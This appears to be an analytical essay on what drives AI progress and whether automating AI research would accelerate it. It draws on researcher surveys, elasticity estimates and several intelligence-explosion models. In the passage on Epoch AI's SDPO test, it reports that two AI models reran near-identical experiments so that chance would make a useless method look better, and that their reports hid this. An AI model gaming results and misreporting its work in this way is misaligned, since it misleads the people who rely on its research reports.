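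Halving the number of researchers cuts research effort by less than half if those who remain keep all the computers. Suppose labor accounts for a third of effort, as its share of OpenAI's research spending suggests, and the elasticity of substitution between labor and computers is 1. Effort then falls to 2^(−1/3), or 79%, of its former level, and 2^(−λ/3) replaces 2^(−λ) in the formula.

Algorithms also account for only part of overall progress. Ho and colleagues (2024) estimate that they contributed 42% of the growth in effective compute on a log scale, while training compute, which grew about a millionfold, contributed the other 58%. A 30% reduction in algorithmic progress would therefore reduce overall progress by about 13%.

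| What falls by half, and what counts as progress | Effort grows 1.2x a year | 1.8x a year | 3x a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| All effort; algorithms only | 21–30% | 11–12% | 6% |
| All effort; all progress | 9–13% | 5% | 3% |
| Researchers only; algorithms only | 7–10% | 4% | 2% |
| Researchers only; all progress | 3–4% | 2% | 1% |

The ranges are for λ between 0.5 and 1. The lower left corner of the table is not quite coherent, because total effort can't grow by only 20% a year if two thirds of it is compute that grows several times as fast. The columns on the right are the appropriate ones if compute counts as effort.

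By the strictest accounting, halving the number of researchers would have reduced the decade's progress by 1% to 4%, or between one and five months. The respondents' answers are many times higher. Some of them probably reject this accounting, with good reason, because researchers also built the datasets, wrote the software that lets thousands of chips work together, and persuaded investors that larger training runs would pay off. If having half as many researchers would have slowed all of this work, the top row of the table better describes what respondents imagined than the bottom row does.

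Another published model gives researchers a much larger role. Douglas and Verstyuk (2025), in *Progress in Artificial Intelligence and its Determinants*, model the yearly output of AI research as proportional to K^0.2·L^0.8, where K is the stock of computing power and L is the number of computer scientists and systems analysts. They took these exponents from US national accounts rather than fitting them to AI data. In those accounts, pay makes up about 80% of the value added by companies that provide research and development services. With the exponents fixed, their model follows the growth of AI papers, patents and benchmark results reasonably well over several decades.

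In this model, halving the number of researchers cuts annual output by 43%. If we replace 0.8 with a leading lab's labor share of one third, the cut is 21%. The survey answers of 25% and 30% lie between these figures, closer to the lab's. This is roughly what we would expect, since many respondents were academics, who have far fewer chips per person than a lab does. Douglas and Verstyuk also assume that doubling both inputs doubles output, so their model sets λ to 1 by construction and can't be used to estimate how much researchers duplicate each other's work.

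### Answers that exceed the whole

One test for hardware, data and algorithms doesn't require an estimate of λ. If progress is a sum of contributions on a log scale, removing half of one input's contribution reduces progress by half of that contribution. The reduction is therefore at most 50%, even if that input had produced all of the progress.

Doubling the loss therefore gives the implied share of past progress. The median answer for algorithms was 50% in both years, which implies that algorithms produced 100% of the progress. The 2022 median for data was also 50%, which implies that data produced another 100%. The hardware question removes only 46% of the fall in cost on a log scale, so the 2022 median of 60% that AI Impacts found implies a share of 60/46, or 130%, for hardware prices. In 2016 the implied shares were 100% for algorithms, 80% for data and 108% for hardware, so hardware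 alone exceeded 100% in both years.

The changes respondents were asked to imagine also differ in size. If an input grew a thousandfold, it doubled about ten times. Halving its level (as for effort and funding) removes one of those doublings. Halving its growth (as for hardware, and on one reading for data and algorithms) removes about five. This difference alone could explain why effort and funding had the two lowest medians in 2022, but not why respondents in the 2023 survey also put algorithms near the bottom.

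### How others divide the progress

Published estimates divide past progress among inputs so that the shares add up to 100%, usually by using the Shapley value from game theory. An analyst starts with an old model and swaps in a newer model's inputs one at a time, recording how much each swap helps. The benefit of each swap depends on which inputs the analyst has already swapped, so the Shapley value averages it over every possible order.

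Ho and colleagues (2024) used this method on pairs of language models and attributed 60% to 95% of the improvement to larger training runs and 5% to 40% to better algorithms. The table shows how the split changes when the older model is from 2012 and the newer model is more recent.

| Newer model | More parameters | More data | Better algorithms |
|---|---|---|---|
| LSTM (2016) | 13% | 47% | 41% |
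| Transformer (2018) | 41% | 26% | 33% |
| GPT-2 (2019) | 43% | 33% | 25% |
| GPT-3 (2021) | 49% | 32% | 19% |

Image recognition followed a similar course. Erdil and Besiroglu (2022), in *Algorithmic progress in computer vision*, attributed 71% of the improvement from AlexNet to ResNeXt-101 to algorithms, but only 25% of the improvement from ResNeXt-101 to BiT-L. Over the whole period, they judged algorithms and compute to be roughly equally important. Data accounted for 10% to 30%.

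These shares are for pre-training or image recognition, and they leave out methods that improve a language model after its main training. We can roughly estimate the share for all of training using the benchmark-based capability scale of Ho and colleagues (2025). Each unit of natural log compute adds 0.168 to a model's score on this scale, and better algorithms add 0.297 a year to the scores of the leading models. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), training compute for the largest models has grown about 5x a year, which would add 0.168 × ln 5, or 0.27, a year. Algorithms would then account for 52% of the progress. When Ho and colleagues instead compared individual models with similar training compute, they found a median gain of about 0.4 a year, which raises the share to 60%.

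Halving the shares gives the estimated loss from halving the contribution of algorithms, which is 3% to 20% for language models before post-training, 12% to 35% for image recognition, and 26% to 30% for benchmark scores. All are below the median answer of 50%. That median was the same in the 2016 and 2022 surveys, although respondents in 2016 had some reason to answer higher because their decade ended when algorithms still contributed a large share.

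Halving the growth of training compute would have reduced the improvement in language models by 30% to 48%. This estimate is much closer to the survey's answers about hardware, but the survey asked only about the price of computing. On a log scale, a 20-fold fall in price explains only about 22% of a millionfold rise in training compute. The rest came mainly from higher spending.

If budgets had stayed the same and chips had cost four times as much by the end, training compute would have risen 250,000-fold instead of a millionfold, which is 10% less growth in orders of magnitude. Since compute contributed 58% of progress, this would have reduced progress by about 6%. Labs would also have run fewer experiments, which could have slowed algorithmic progress. Even if algorithmic progress had slowed by the same 10%, the total loss would be no more than 10%, a sixth of the median answer in 2022.

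A respondent who thinks of computing in general, instead of the largest training runs, would reach a different answer. Douglas and Verstyuk find that the total stock of computing power in the United States grew almost entirely because prices fell. In their model, quadrupling the price of computing reduces the growth of research output by 0.4 doublings over a decade. AI papers and patents doubled about once per decade over the long run, so this is a 40% loss, not far from the survey medians of 50% and 60%. But benchmark results doubled every two and a half to three years, so by that measure the loss is only 10% to 12%.

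### Why the answers are so high

Complementary inputs are the explanation that best fits what researchers know about the technology. Because the transformer saves more compute in larger training runs, the answers about hardware and algorithms should both include some of the same loss. The curves that Gundlach and colleagues fitted give a rough measure of this. In the earlier example, the field moved from an LSTM trained with 10^16 FLOP to a transformer trained with 10^22 FLOP. To get the same result with LSTMs alone, it would have needed 10^9.1 times as much compute as it started with.

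Halving the growth of compute on a log scale leaves the transformer with only 10^19 FLOP and reduces the gain to 5.1 factors of ten, a loss of 44%. Halving the transformer's advantage instead, with compute back at 10^22 FLOP, reduces the gain to 7.6 factors of ten, a loss of 17%. The two losses sum to 61%, compared with 50% if the contributions simply added. In the 2022 survey, the medians for hardware and algorithms sum to 110%, so complementarity of this strength explains about a fifth of the excess over 50%.

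Stronger complementarity would explain more. Cunningham and colleagues illustrate algorithms that need compute with an extreme case in which capabilities equal min(A, T)·T, where T is training compute. If A and T each double ten times, capabilities double twenty times. Halving the doublings of A removes five of those twenty, or 25%, and halving the doublings of T removes ten, or 50%. The sum is 75%, still well short of 110%.

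Losses of 50% from algorithms and 50% from data would require progress to depend entirely on whichever input had grown the least. The history of language models contradicts this. Ho and colleagues (2024) attribute 93% of the improvement between the 2018 transformer and GPT-3 to more parameters and data, which would have been impossible if algorithms had been a strict limit. Even a strict limit couldn't produce the 60% loss for hardware. That would require the later part of the fall in prices to have done more for AI than the earlier part, for example because important abilities appear only above a certain scale. Individual abilities may well behave like this, but Cunningham and colleagues note that capability on the combined benchmark scale has risen almost in a straight line with the logarithm of compute.

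Overlapping categories also add to the total. A larger dataset takes more compute to train on, so its benefits count as both data and compute, and better-chosen text can count as data or as an algorithm. In the comparison of the 2012 model with GPT-3, we can count all scaling as compute (81%), all use of data as data (49%), and all gains in efficiency as algorithms (19%). The shares then sum to 149%, and the losses from halving each one sum to 75% instead of 50%. Overlap adds more than the measured complementarity does, but the 2022 medians for these three inputs sum to 160%.

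Differences between respondents can explain little of the excess. Chance could move any of the medians by about ten points, but the excess is far larger, and for hardware it appears within single answers.

Misunderstanding the scale doesn't explain the excess either, because correcting the answers of people who reversed it would raise the 2022 median for hardware, which is already too high.

The remaining explanation is that respondents did not count doublings. Ho and colleagues (2024) estimate that effective compute grew about 22 billion-fold, or 34 doublings, from 2014 to 2023. The table compares the 2022 medians with the loss in doublings and the loss in the final level, using that estimate and an r of 1.

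| Imagined change | Doublings lost | Loss counted in doublings | Median answer, 2022 | Loss in the final level |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Half the research effort | 1 | 3% | 25% | 50% |
| Half the funding | 2 | 6% | 35% | 75% |
| Hardware cost falls 5-fold, not 20-fold | 2 | 6% | 60% | 75% |
| Algorithms half as good at the end | 1 | 3% | 50% | 50% |
| Half as many doublings of algorithms | 7.2 | 21% | 50% | 99% |

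In the funding row, labs train on half the compute and do half as much research. The hardware row leaves out the effect of running fewer experiments.

Every median lies within the range between the two measures, and only one is at its edge. The respondents overestimated the importance of every input if progress is counted in doublings, but underestimated most of them if it is counted in final levels. Researchers who judge progress by what AI systems can do, which is neither a logarithm nor a quantity of compute, would plausibly give answers between the two. This explains more of the pattern than any of the other causes. It is also the simplest explanation for the answers about algorithms, since respondents could easily take "half as much progress" in algorithms to mean half as much progress in AI.

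An explanation that allows anything between 3% and 50% for research effort would fit almost any median answer, so its fit with the respondents' median is weak evidence that they were right.

### Where people actually disagree

The table below gives every estimate in doublings or in shares of measured improvement, along with its distance from the 2022 median in percentage points.

| Input | Median judgment, 2016 and 2022 | Estimate | Gap | Likeliest cause |
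|---|---|---|---|---|
| Researcher effort | 30%, 25% | 21–30% if effort grew 1.2x a year; 11–12% if it grew 1.8x | 0 to 14 points | How broadly one counts research effort |
| Hardware prices | 50%, 60% | 6–10% with unchanged budgets; 27% if cheaper chips caused all growth in training compute | 33 to 54 points | Crediting prices with growth that came from spending; judging by final levels |
| Training data | 40%, 50% | 2% if datasets were half as large; 15–16% if they had half the growth; 25% if better use of data also counts | 25 to 48 points | An undefined change; overlap with compute and algorithms |
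| Algorithms | 50%, 50% | 3–20% for language models; 12–35% for images; 26–30% for benchmarks | 15 to 47 points | Judging by final levels |

The estimates for data come from the split between the 2012 model and the largest language models of 2021, in which more data accounted for 30% to 32% of the improvement. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, training datasets have grown about 2.5x a year, or 13 doublings in a decade. If datasets had ended up half as large, they would have doubled one fewer time, which would have removed about 2% of all progress. A respondent who instead imagined half the growth would have removed six or seven doublings. The survey's wording allows either reading, so a large part of the gap between the answers and the estimates may come from respondents who imagined a much bigger change than the one used in the estimates.

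The economists' estimates for researcher effort differ more from each other than from the respondents' answers. The estimate falls from 30% to 11% when an analyst counts papers on language models instead of a broader field, and falls much further when chips count as effort. The survey can't determine which count is right, but it shows that most respondents did not think progress depended on a small, fast-growing group that would have been only a few months behind with half its staff.

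There may be a real disagreement about hardware. If respondents did mean that budgets would have stayed the same, they believe that cheaper chips mattered six to ten times as much as the growth of training runs suggests. In their favor, budgets would probably not have stayed the same. Early results on cheap graphics chips persuaded companies to spend more, and with chips at four times the price, some of those results would have come later or not at all. The estimate leaves this out. But to close the gap, budgets would have had to end up about 1,000 times smaller than they were. For a 60% loss of all progress, with algorithms slowing in proportion to compute, training compute could have grown only about 250-fold instead of a millionfold, and higher prices alone explain only a factor of 4 in that 4,000-fold shortfall.

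Grace and colleagues instead see the 2023 answers as evidence against the common view that cheap computing is the main driver of AI progress, because respondents gave the five inputs fairly similar importance. This is weak evidence, since complementary inputs would be similarly important even if one had grown far more than the rest. In language modeling, published estimates of the split between algorithms and compute mostly support the common view, if "computing" includes the money spent on it. In image recognition, they support Grace and colleagues, with algorithms and compute about equally important. The survey covered researchers from all over machine learning, and many had probably spent the decade on work more like image recognition than like GPT-3.

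## What the elasticities imply when AI does the research

If AI systems take over research while the stock of chips stays fixed, the elasticities affect both how much the pace of progress jumps when the new labor arrives and whether it then keeps rising, because better algorithms supply more AI labor, or falls as ideas run out. These effects are separate, so a lab could see a large jump followed by a long slowdown, or a small jump followed by acceleration. METR's estimate that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as before concerns the jump, and gives little information about whether progress would then speed up or slow down.

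### Thirty times the labor

Suppose a lab's research labor rises 30-fold overnight and nothing else changes. If σ is 1 and labor has an exponent of 0.4, research effort rises by a factor of 30^0.4, or about 3.9. If σ is 0.5 and labor and experiment compute have equal weights, the factor is

1 / (0.5 + 0.5/30) ≈ 1.9

and no amount of labor could raise it above 2. With 900 times the labor, the first formula gives 15x and the second still gives 2x.

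Discoveries speed up by the same factors only if λ is 1. With λ = 0.6, the 30-fold increase in researchers makes them arrive 2.3 or 1.5 times as fast. Overall AI progress speeds up even less, because training compute has stopped growing. If algorithms and compute each supplied half of past progress, then even with λ = 1 the lab's progress is a little under twice as fast as before in the first case and slightly slower than before in the second.

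The speedup also depends on whether the extra labor comes from more researchers or faster ones. For its scenario of 900 times the labor, Forethought uses a formula that gives the number of copies an exponent of 0.3, to allow for duplicated work, and their speed an exponent of 0.5. Software progress then speeds up 2.8x with 30 times as many researchers, 5.5x with researchers who think 30 times as fast, and 15x with both.

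Forethought compares this with several other estimates, most of them judgments.

| Basis of the estimate | Speed-up of software progress |
|---|---|
| Five researchers' answers about total progress | 10x |
| The same five researchers' answers about separate sources of gain | 28x |
| Researchers' answers to the AI Futures Project about working with less compute | 21x |
| The AI Futures Project's own analysis of separate gains | 5x for AI that codes as well as the best people; 417x for AI that matches the best researchers |
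| Forethought's formula | 15x |

The researchers the AI Futures Project interviewed thought they would progress 40% more slowly with a tenth of the compute. By itself, this estimate implies that ten times as many people sharing the same chips would get six times as much done, an exponent of 0.78 for labor. That is above the whole range Redwood Research considers plausible, but the calculation ignores duplicated work.

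Forethought settles on a median of 8x and a range from 2x to 32x. It goes below most of its own estimates because weaker AI systems will probably have found many of the easy improvements before full automation.

### Whether the pace keeps rising

Suppose again that, after the jump, AI labor grows in proportion to algorithmic efficiency (A) and nothing else limits research. The growth rate of A is then proportional to A^(λ−β). With λ = 0.5 and r = 1.2, β is 0.417 and the exponent is 0.083, so each doubling of A raises its growth rate by about 6%. With r = 0.8, β is 0.625 and the exponent is −0.125, so each doubling lowers the growth rate by about 8%.

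These changes are slow at first. If the first doubling takes a month, ten doublings take 7.8 months when r is 1.2 and 15.2 months when r is 0.8. Over a thousandfold improvement, whether r is above or below 1 therefore changes the time by about a factor of two, no more than the difference between a jump of 3.9x and one of 1.9x. The gap then widens. The next ten doublings take three years when r is 0.8, but when r is 1.2 the equation gives infinitely many doublings within the next ten months. That can't happen, so anyone who uses the equation with r above 1 also has to assume some limit to how good algorithms can get.

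Holding experiment compute fixed weakens the loop well before any such limit is reached. The table compares the growth rate of A after A has risen a thousandfold with the starting growth rate. The return when labor and compute grow together is r, λ is 0.5, and the two inputs start with equal weights.

| Return to research | Compute grows with labor | Compute fixed, σ = 1 | Compute fixed, σ = 0.5 |
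|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 0.42x | 0.07x | 0.02x |
| 1.2 | 1.8x | 0.32x | 0.08x |
| 2.4 | 7.5x | 1.3x | 0.34x |

With σ = 1, holding compute fixed halves the return, so r has to exceed 2 for progress to accelerate. With σ = 0.5, the loss grows with labor. A 1% rise in labor initially raises research effort by 0.5%, but by only 0.33% once labor has doubled and 0.03% once it has grown 30-fold. Even with r = 2.4, the acceleration ends when labor has grown by 40%, and by then the pace has risen by less than 1%. A lab whose labor grew 30-fold on the first day would start far past that point. If labor and compute are complements, a lab with abundant AI researchers can't have an accelerating pace unless better algorithms also reduce the compute its experiments need.

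### Forethought's simulation

Forethought combined the jump, the return to labor and a limit on software in one model and ran it many times with inputs drawn at random from Forethought's ranges. The model assumes σ = 1 and gives a roughly 60% chance that software progress keeps accelerating after the jump, at least for a while.

| Overall AI progress at the recent pace | Chance of making it within one year | Chance of making it within four months |
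|---|---|---|
| At least 3 years' worth | 57% | 41% |
| At least 10 years' worth | 18% | 12% |

Forethought assumes that software supplied half of past progress, so with chips no longer contributing, three years of overall progress requires six years of software progress. A company running steadily at six times the past pace would make that much in a year, and Forethought's range for the jump gives a 60% chance of at least 6x. The chance of at least 20x, enough for ten years of progress, is 17%. The jump followed by a steady pace produces almost the same one-year results as the full model, because runs that speed up roughly offset runs that slow down. The feedback loop matters much more for the four-month results. At a steady pace, the chance of three years of progress in four months would be only 21%, and the chance of ten years would be zero. So the headline figure of three years in one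 depends mostly on judgments about abundant labor and little on estimates of r.

The limit on software is the least certain input. Forethought assumes that software had been doubling every three months, and its median jump shortens this to about 11 days. With its median values and no limit, software would become infinitely good after 11 months. To prevent this, the model reduces r to zero at a limit between 6 and 16 factors of ten above the first AI that can automate research.

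Forethought built this range from guesses. It supposes that training such an AI takes about 10^28 operations and a person's lifetime of learning about 10^24, so AI could improve by roughly four factors of ten before it learns as efficiently as people do. It then adds another 4 to 10 factors of ten for advantages AI could have over a human brain, such as better teaching material and direct communication between copies. It calls the remaining uncertainty massive.

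The three-month doubling time is also partly a judgment. Forethought started from Epoch AI's doubling time of eight or nine months for training efficiency, then shortened it to six months to include post-training and to three months to reflect the value of smarter models.

Two variants gave similar answers for three years of progress. In one, the company uses part of each software gain to shorten its training runs, so that retraining doesn't hold it up, and the results barely change. In the other, AI takes over research gradually, and the chance of ten years of progress in one year rises from 17% to 32%. But that variant also starts with a higher r and a more distant limit, which may explain the whole increase.

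The AI Futures Project's forecast, published with its scenario *AI 2027*, depends less on r and, according to Forethought, more on estimates of how long human researchers would take to develop superhuman AI without AI's help. It combines these estimates with speed-ups like those in the first table. Both the estimates and the speed-ups are judgments. The AI Futures Project also forecasts a faster acceleration than Forethought, whose model gives only about a 20% chance of one quicker than the project's median.

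### Fifteen percent per point

Cunningham and colleagues ask whether today's AI can already sustain an acceleration. They measure capability in points on the Epoch Capabilities Index, where Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point more than Opus 4.7. They take r to be 1 and estimate from published models that each unit of natural-log compute, a 2.7-fold increase, adds about 6.5 points. If better algorithms raise the score as much as extra compute does, progress sustains its own acceleration when

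1 × 6.5 × (gain in research effort per point) > 1

so each point has to bring at least 15% more research effort.

Opus 4.8 scores 16 points more than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Anthropic released in February 2025. Cunningham and colleagues assume that AI did not yet raise engineers' productivity then, and use the 4x gain that Anthropic's staff reported in 2026 as the total gain over those 16 points. That works out to about 9% per point, since 4^(1/16) is about 1.09. Reaching the threshold would have taken a gain of nearly 12x over the same 16 points.

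The 6.5 is a slope fitted to data, and r comes from published growth rates, but the 4x is the staff's judgment and very likely too high. The 4x also refers only to staff productivity, while the threshold concerns total research effort. If labor makes up a third of effort, making staff four times as productive raises research effort only 1.6-fold, or 3% per point.

The threshold is also uncertain. It falls to 8% if r is 1.9, the estimate based on papers about language models, and the 9% figure would then exceed it. However, that estimate of r ignores the growth of chips. The 9% figure is also an average over 16 points, so it doesn't show any recent change. If productivity had doubled over the first 12 points and doubled again over the last four, the gain over those last four would be about 19% per point. Cunningham and colleagues think the response is increasing, and Chan and colleagues think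 newer systems are probably approaching the threshold.

Cunningham and colleagues also describe a method that doesn't use self-reports. It multiplies the share of research spending that goes to running AI researchers by the value of one index point relative to having more copies. Work from 2023 implies a point is worth about as much as 15% to 30% more copies. Running AI researchers would have to take up at least half of a lab's research spending to reach the threshold, which is probably far more than it does now.

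Crossing the threshold might produce only a short acceleration. Suppose two parts of training each use half the compute, and AI can improve only one of them. However fast that part improves, overall efficiency can at most double. Cunningham and colleagues expect short accelerations like this, with the largest gains where AI can easily check its own results, as it can when making a model run faster.

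### Cheaper AI labor and more capable AI labor

In the standard equation, enough weak researchers can replace any strong one. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* uses the example of Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's first GPT models, to illustrate the problem. The equation implies that some number of first-year computer science students would do better AI research than Radford.

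Its author, Karthik Tadepalli, instead divides research into tasks. Capability is the share of tasks that AI can do, and efficiency is how much work it does on them per unit of compute. Acceleration requires a return above 1 on both. If only efficiency improves, the tasks left to people limit the pace of research. If only capability improves, the same chips are spread over more tasks, and the total amount of AI labor doesn't grow.

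The return on efficiency, like r, is a ratio of growth rates. Tadepalli divides efficiency growth of 0.92 a year, in logarithms, by staff growth of 0.86 to get 1.07. The return on capability is based on METR's time horizon, which measures the length of the tasks that AI can complete and has doubled every 131 days since 2023. Tadepalli attributes 46% of this growth to software. He estimates from the lengths of METR's test tasks that each doubling lets AI take over about 60% of the work that only people could do before it. With σ between tasks set to 0.61, the return on capability is 3.45.

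When Tadepalli drew the inputs at random from their ranges, the return on efficiency exceeded 1 in 56% of cases, the return on capability did in 85%, and both did in 49%. Tadepalli warns against reading the 49% as the probability of an intelligence explosion, because the data are too noisy and come from past rather than current AI development.

The result depends on counting only staff as research effort. In Ho and Whitfill's calculation for OpenAI, which includes experiment compute, effort grows by 1.15 a year. The return on efficiency then falls to 0.80, while the return on capability is still about 2.6.

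Efficiency growth is also the most important input in the simulation. Knowing it exactly would remove 45% of the uncertainty about the outcome, compared with only 2% for σ. This σ measures how easily one research task can replace another. The model doesn't include experiment compute, so the 2% is not evidence that a shortage of chips for experiments would be harmless.

### Loops through chips and the economy

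AI could also design better chips, speed up their production, and earn money that pays for more of them. Forethought's *Once AI research is automated, will AI progress accelerate?* estimates that the software loop has about a 50% chance of sustaining acceleration by itself, compared with about 65% for better chip technology alone and about 80% for chip production alone.

Feedback loops that are each too weak to sustain an acceleration can sustain one together. Suppose that a 1% improvement in software speeds up further gains in software by 0.8% and in chips by 0.3%, and that a 1% improvement in chips speeds up further gains in chips by 0.8% and in software by 0.3%. Neither technology could sustain an acceleration alone, since 0.8 is less than 1. But if both improve by 1%, further gains in each come 1.1% faster, and since 1.1 is more than 1, both growth rates rise.

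Davidson, Halperin and colleagues (2026), in *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?*, work out the general condition for explosive growth with any number of connected technologies, including the effect of higher output on research budgets. In a simple simulation calibrated to trends in AI progress, full automation of software research and 5% automation of other research lead to a singularity, in which growth becomes infinite, within six years. They also find that tasks AI can't yet do don't prevent a singularity if automation advances fast enough. The automation levels are assumptions, so the six years don't start from today.

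These loops are slower than the software loop and are not part of a software-only acceleration. They matter here mainly because a shortage of chips might delay an acceleration without ending it.

| Model | Mainly estimated from data | Mainly judged or assumed | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forethought | Starting value of r, from computer vision | Size of the jump; adjustments to r; σ = 1; limit on software | About 60% chance that progress keeps accelerating |
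| AI Futures Project | Less use of measured returns | Time people would need without AI; speed-up from each kind of AI | Faster than about 80% of Forethought's runs |
| Cunningham and colleagues | r; index points gained from more compute | Staff productivity; no gain before 2025 | 9% per point, below the threshold of 15% |
| *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* | Growth of efficiency, staff and time horizons | σ between tasks; spread of task lengths beyond the data | Both returns above 1 in 49% of draws |
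| Davidson and colleagues | Trends in AI progress | How much research AI automates in each sector | Singularity within six years |

### What surveyed researchers said about an explosion

AI Impacts asked machine learning researchers about the argument that once AI does nearly all research and development, its improvements will speed up technological progress, including progress in AI, and that within five years this loop could make progress more than ten times as fast. In 2016, 51% of respondents thought the argument had at least about an even chance of being broadly correct, as did 54% in 2022 and a majority in 2023.

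Respondents were more doubtful that change would come quickly. The median respondent in 2016 gave a 20% chance that global technological progress would accelerate dramatically within two years of human-level AI, and a 10% chance that machines would be vastly better than people at every task by then. The 2022 medians for similar questions about the first thirty years were 80% and 60%.

The 20% is not directly comparable to Forethought's 18% chance of ten years of AI progress in one year, because the survey question covers all technology, including fields that depend on laboratories, factories and clinical trials, while Forethought's model covers only AI. The argument is also easy to accept because its wording requires only that the loop "could" have this effect.

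What respondents said about researcher effort is compatible with expecting AI to make progress ten times as fast. If a 25% loss from halving the number of researchers describes the immediate response, λ is about 0.42, and a tenfold speed-up takes 240 times as many researchers. The 2016 answer of 30% gives λ = 0.51 and about 90 times as many. Chan and colleagues calculate that one leading developer's chips could run the equivalent of at least millions of top researchers, compared with the thousands that such companies employ now, so AI could supply the increase. But this calculation extrapolates from half as many researchers to 90 or 240 times as many, and if σ = 0.5, no number of researchers would produce a tenfold speed-up.

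### Whether AI labor behaves like human labor

Applying these estimates of r to AI assumes that AI labor has the same returns as human labor. The agents that stalled on the NanoGPT speedrun are one reason to doubt this, and tests on more open-ended research provide others.

*Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes an Epoch AI test of whether AI can invent a training method as good as one people had recently published. The human method, Self-Distillation Policy Optimization (SDPO), has a model teach itself from its earlier mistakes. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol had not seen the SDPO paper. Each got 3,000 hours of AI chip time and no internet access, and had to come up with ideas, test them and write up the results.

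Neither model found anything comparable. On a generous reading, Sol's method achieved 35% of SDPO's gains, but it made training much slower. After Owen and Bye corrected for the slowdown and excluded gains from repeated runs, 15% remained. Even that improvement seems to have come from methods Sol already had access to. Fable 5's method didn't improve performance at all. Both models had rerun nearly identical experiments so that chance differences would make a useless method look better, and their reports obscured this or left it out.

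Newer models, whose training data probably included the SDPO paper, did better but didn't match it. GPT-6 Astra got the highest score by partly rebuilding SDPO. Fable 5.1 tried to implement the method and gave up after several failed experiments, so coming up with ideas is not the only obstacle.

The test covers only one invention, and since every model had a fixed budget, it doesn't measure an elasticity. It does show how an elasticity estimated from human researchers could mislead when applied to AI. If λ is 0.5, a hundred times the labor makes discoveries arrive ten times as fast, but a hundred copies of a model that can't find a good idea may just produce a hundred misleading reports that someone has to check. If a project takes a person 100 hours and checking an AI's version takes 20, that person can complete projects at most five times as fast with AI, however many copies the lab runs.

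*AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research* reports a similar result from two case studies. Agents did all the engineering for research questions taken from unpublished papers, but those papers' authors rejected the results. According to the report, success on narrow tasks with easily checked answers may not carry over to open-ended work.

*An apple picking model for AI R&D*, by Tom Cunningham and Manish Shetty, offers an explanation. It treats research improvements as apples on a tree, and each AI system can pick those up to a certain height. More copies of a system pick the low apples sooner, but only a better model reaches higher ones. In the NanoGPT speedrun, for example, people contributed Muon, an optimizer that came out of original research and cut training time by 21%. Elsewhere, an AI system improved a piece of chip software by more than 15% over the best human versions, but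 the experts who set the task said its strategy resembled the best human ones and was just better executed. If this explanation is right, r for AI depends on how much each generation of models improves on the last, and the record of human research contains nothing comparable.

AI labor also has an advantage over human labor in that it can increase in speed as well as in number, and by Forethought's formula extra speed is more valuable than extra numbers. Its judgment is improving too. In an Anthropic comparison that Cunningham and colleagues cite, Claude Mythos Preview made better decisions about AI research than people did 64% of the time in April 2026, up from 50% for Claude models released in 2025. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, say that these abilities are also getting harder to measure. Owen and Bye also describe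 progress as exceptionally fast and plan to repeat their test, so its current results may not apply to the next generation of models.

### The case for acceleration and the case against

The case for acceleration begins with the increase in labor. Going from thousands of researchers to the equivalent of millions is a thousandfold increase, which raises research effort about 16-fold even with an exponent of 0.4. Chan and colleagues calculate that, at the current pace of efficiency gains, a fully automated workforce would grow another 100-fold within months or years. The number of researchers in the United States took seven decades to grow that much. Most central estimates of r for AI software are close to 1 or above it. Chan and colleagues find that if r stays between 1.2 and 1.9 and nothing else slows progress, AI progress becomes ten times as fast within about a year and a half.

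That date depends on their λ of 1.40. For a given r and starting pace, the time needed is inversely proportional to λ, so a more conventional value of 0.5 would lengthen it from a year and a half to more than four years. An acceleration would still follow, but companies and governments would have much more time to react.

AI research may also be easier to automate than most work, because it is almost entirely digital and AI can test many changes quickly and learn from the results. A shortage of human-written data would matter less for skills that AI can practice in this way. Chan and colleagues note that the supply of internet text will probably grow too slowly after 2028 to support even the present pace, but progress in mathematics and coding already relies largely on problems that models attempt and check for themselves.

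The first argument against acceleration is that experiments need chips. If useful experiments have to grow along with the most advanced models, the limited evidence on σ implies that a software-only acceleration can't happen, as Chan and colleagues acknowledge. The historical estimates of r are also probably too high for a lab whose hardware stays the same, because some past gains depended on larger training runs.

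Time is another limit. If an idea needs twenty experiments in a row and each takes a week, the work will take at least twenty weeks, however many researchers there are. Epoch AI's *Parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity* presents limits on parallel work as a possible cause of delay. Better planning could remove some steps, and smaller experiments could shorten others.

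An acceleration might also be narrow. Cunningham and colleagues consider it plausible that AI will rapidly get better at coding, mathematics and improving algorithms while vision, judgment and the ability to learn in unfamiliar settings lag behind. Their condition for acceleration includes only the abilities AI research needs, so it could be met while the rest of the economy changed little. They add that a narrow system might discover a much more efficient way of learning, which would then spread to everything else.

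The case for a large jump is stronger than the case for a sustained acceleration on fixed chips. A jump of several times requires only that AI can do most research work and that σ is not far below 1. A sustained acceleration requires two more things. First, r must stay above 1 after correcting for the lack of growth in compute, and the corrected estimates run from about 0.3 to 1.2. Second, AI labor must keep finding deeper improvements, which Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol did not manage in Epoch AI's test. Both requirements are easier to meet if experiments on small models reliably predict what will work in large ones.
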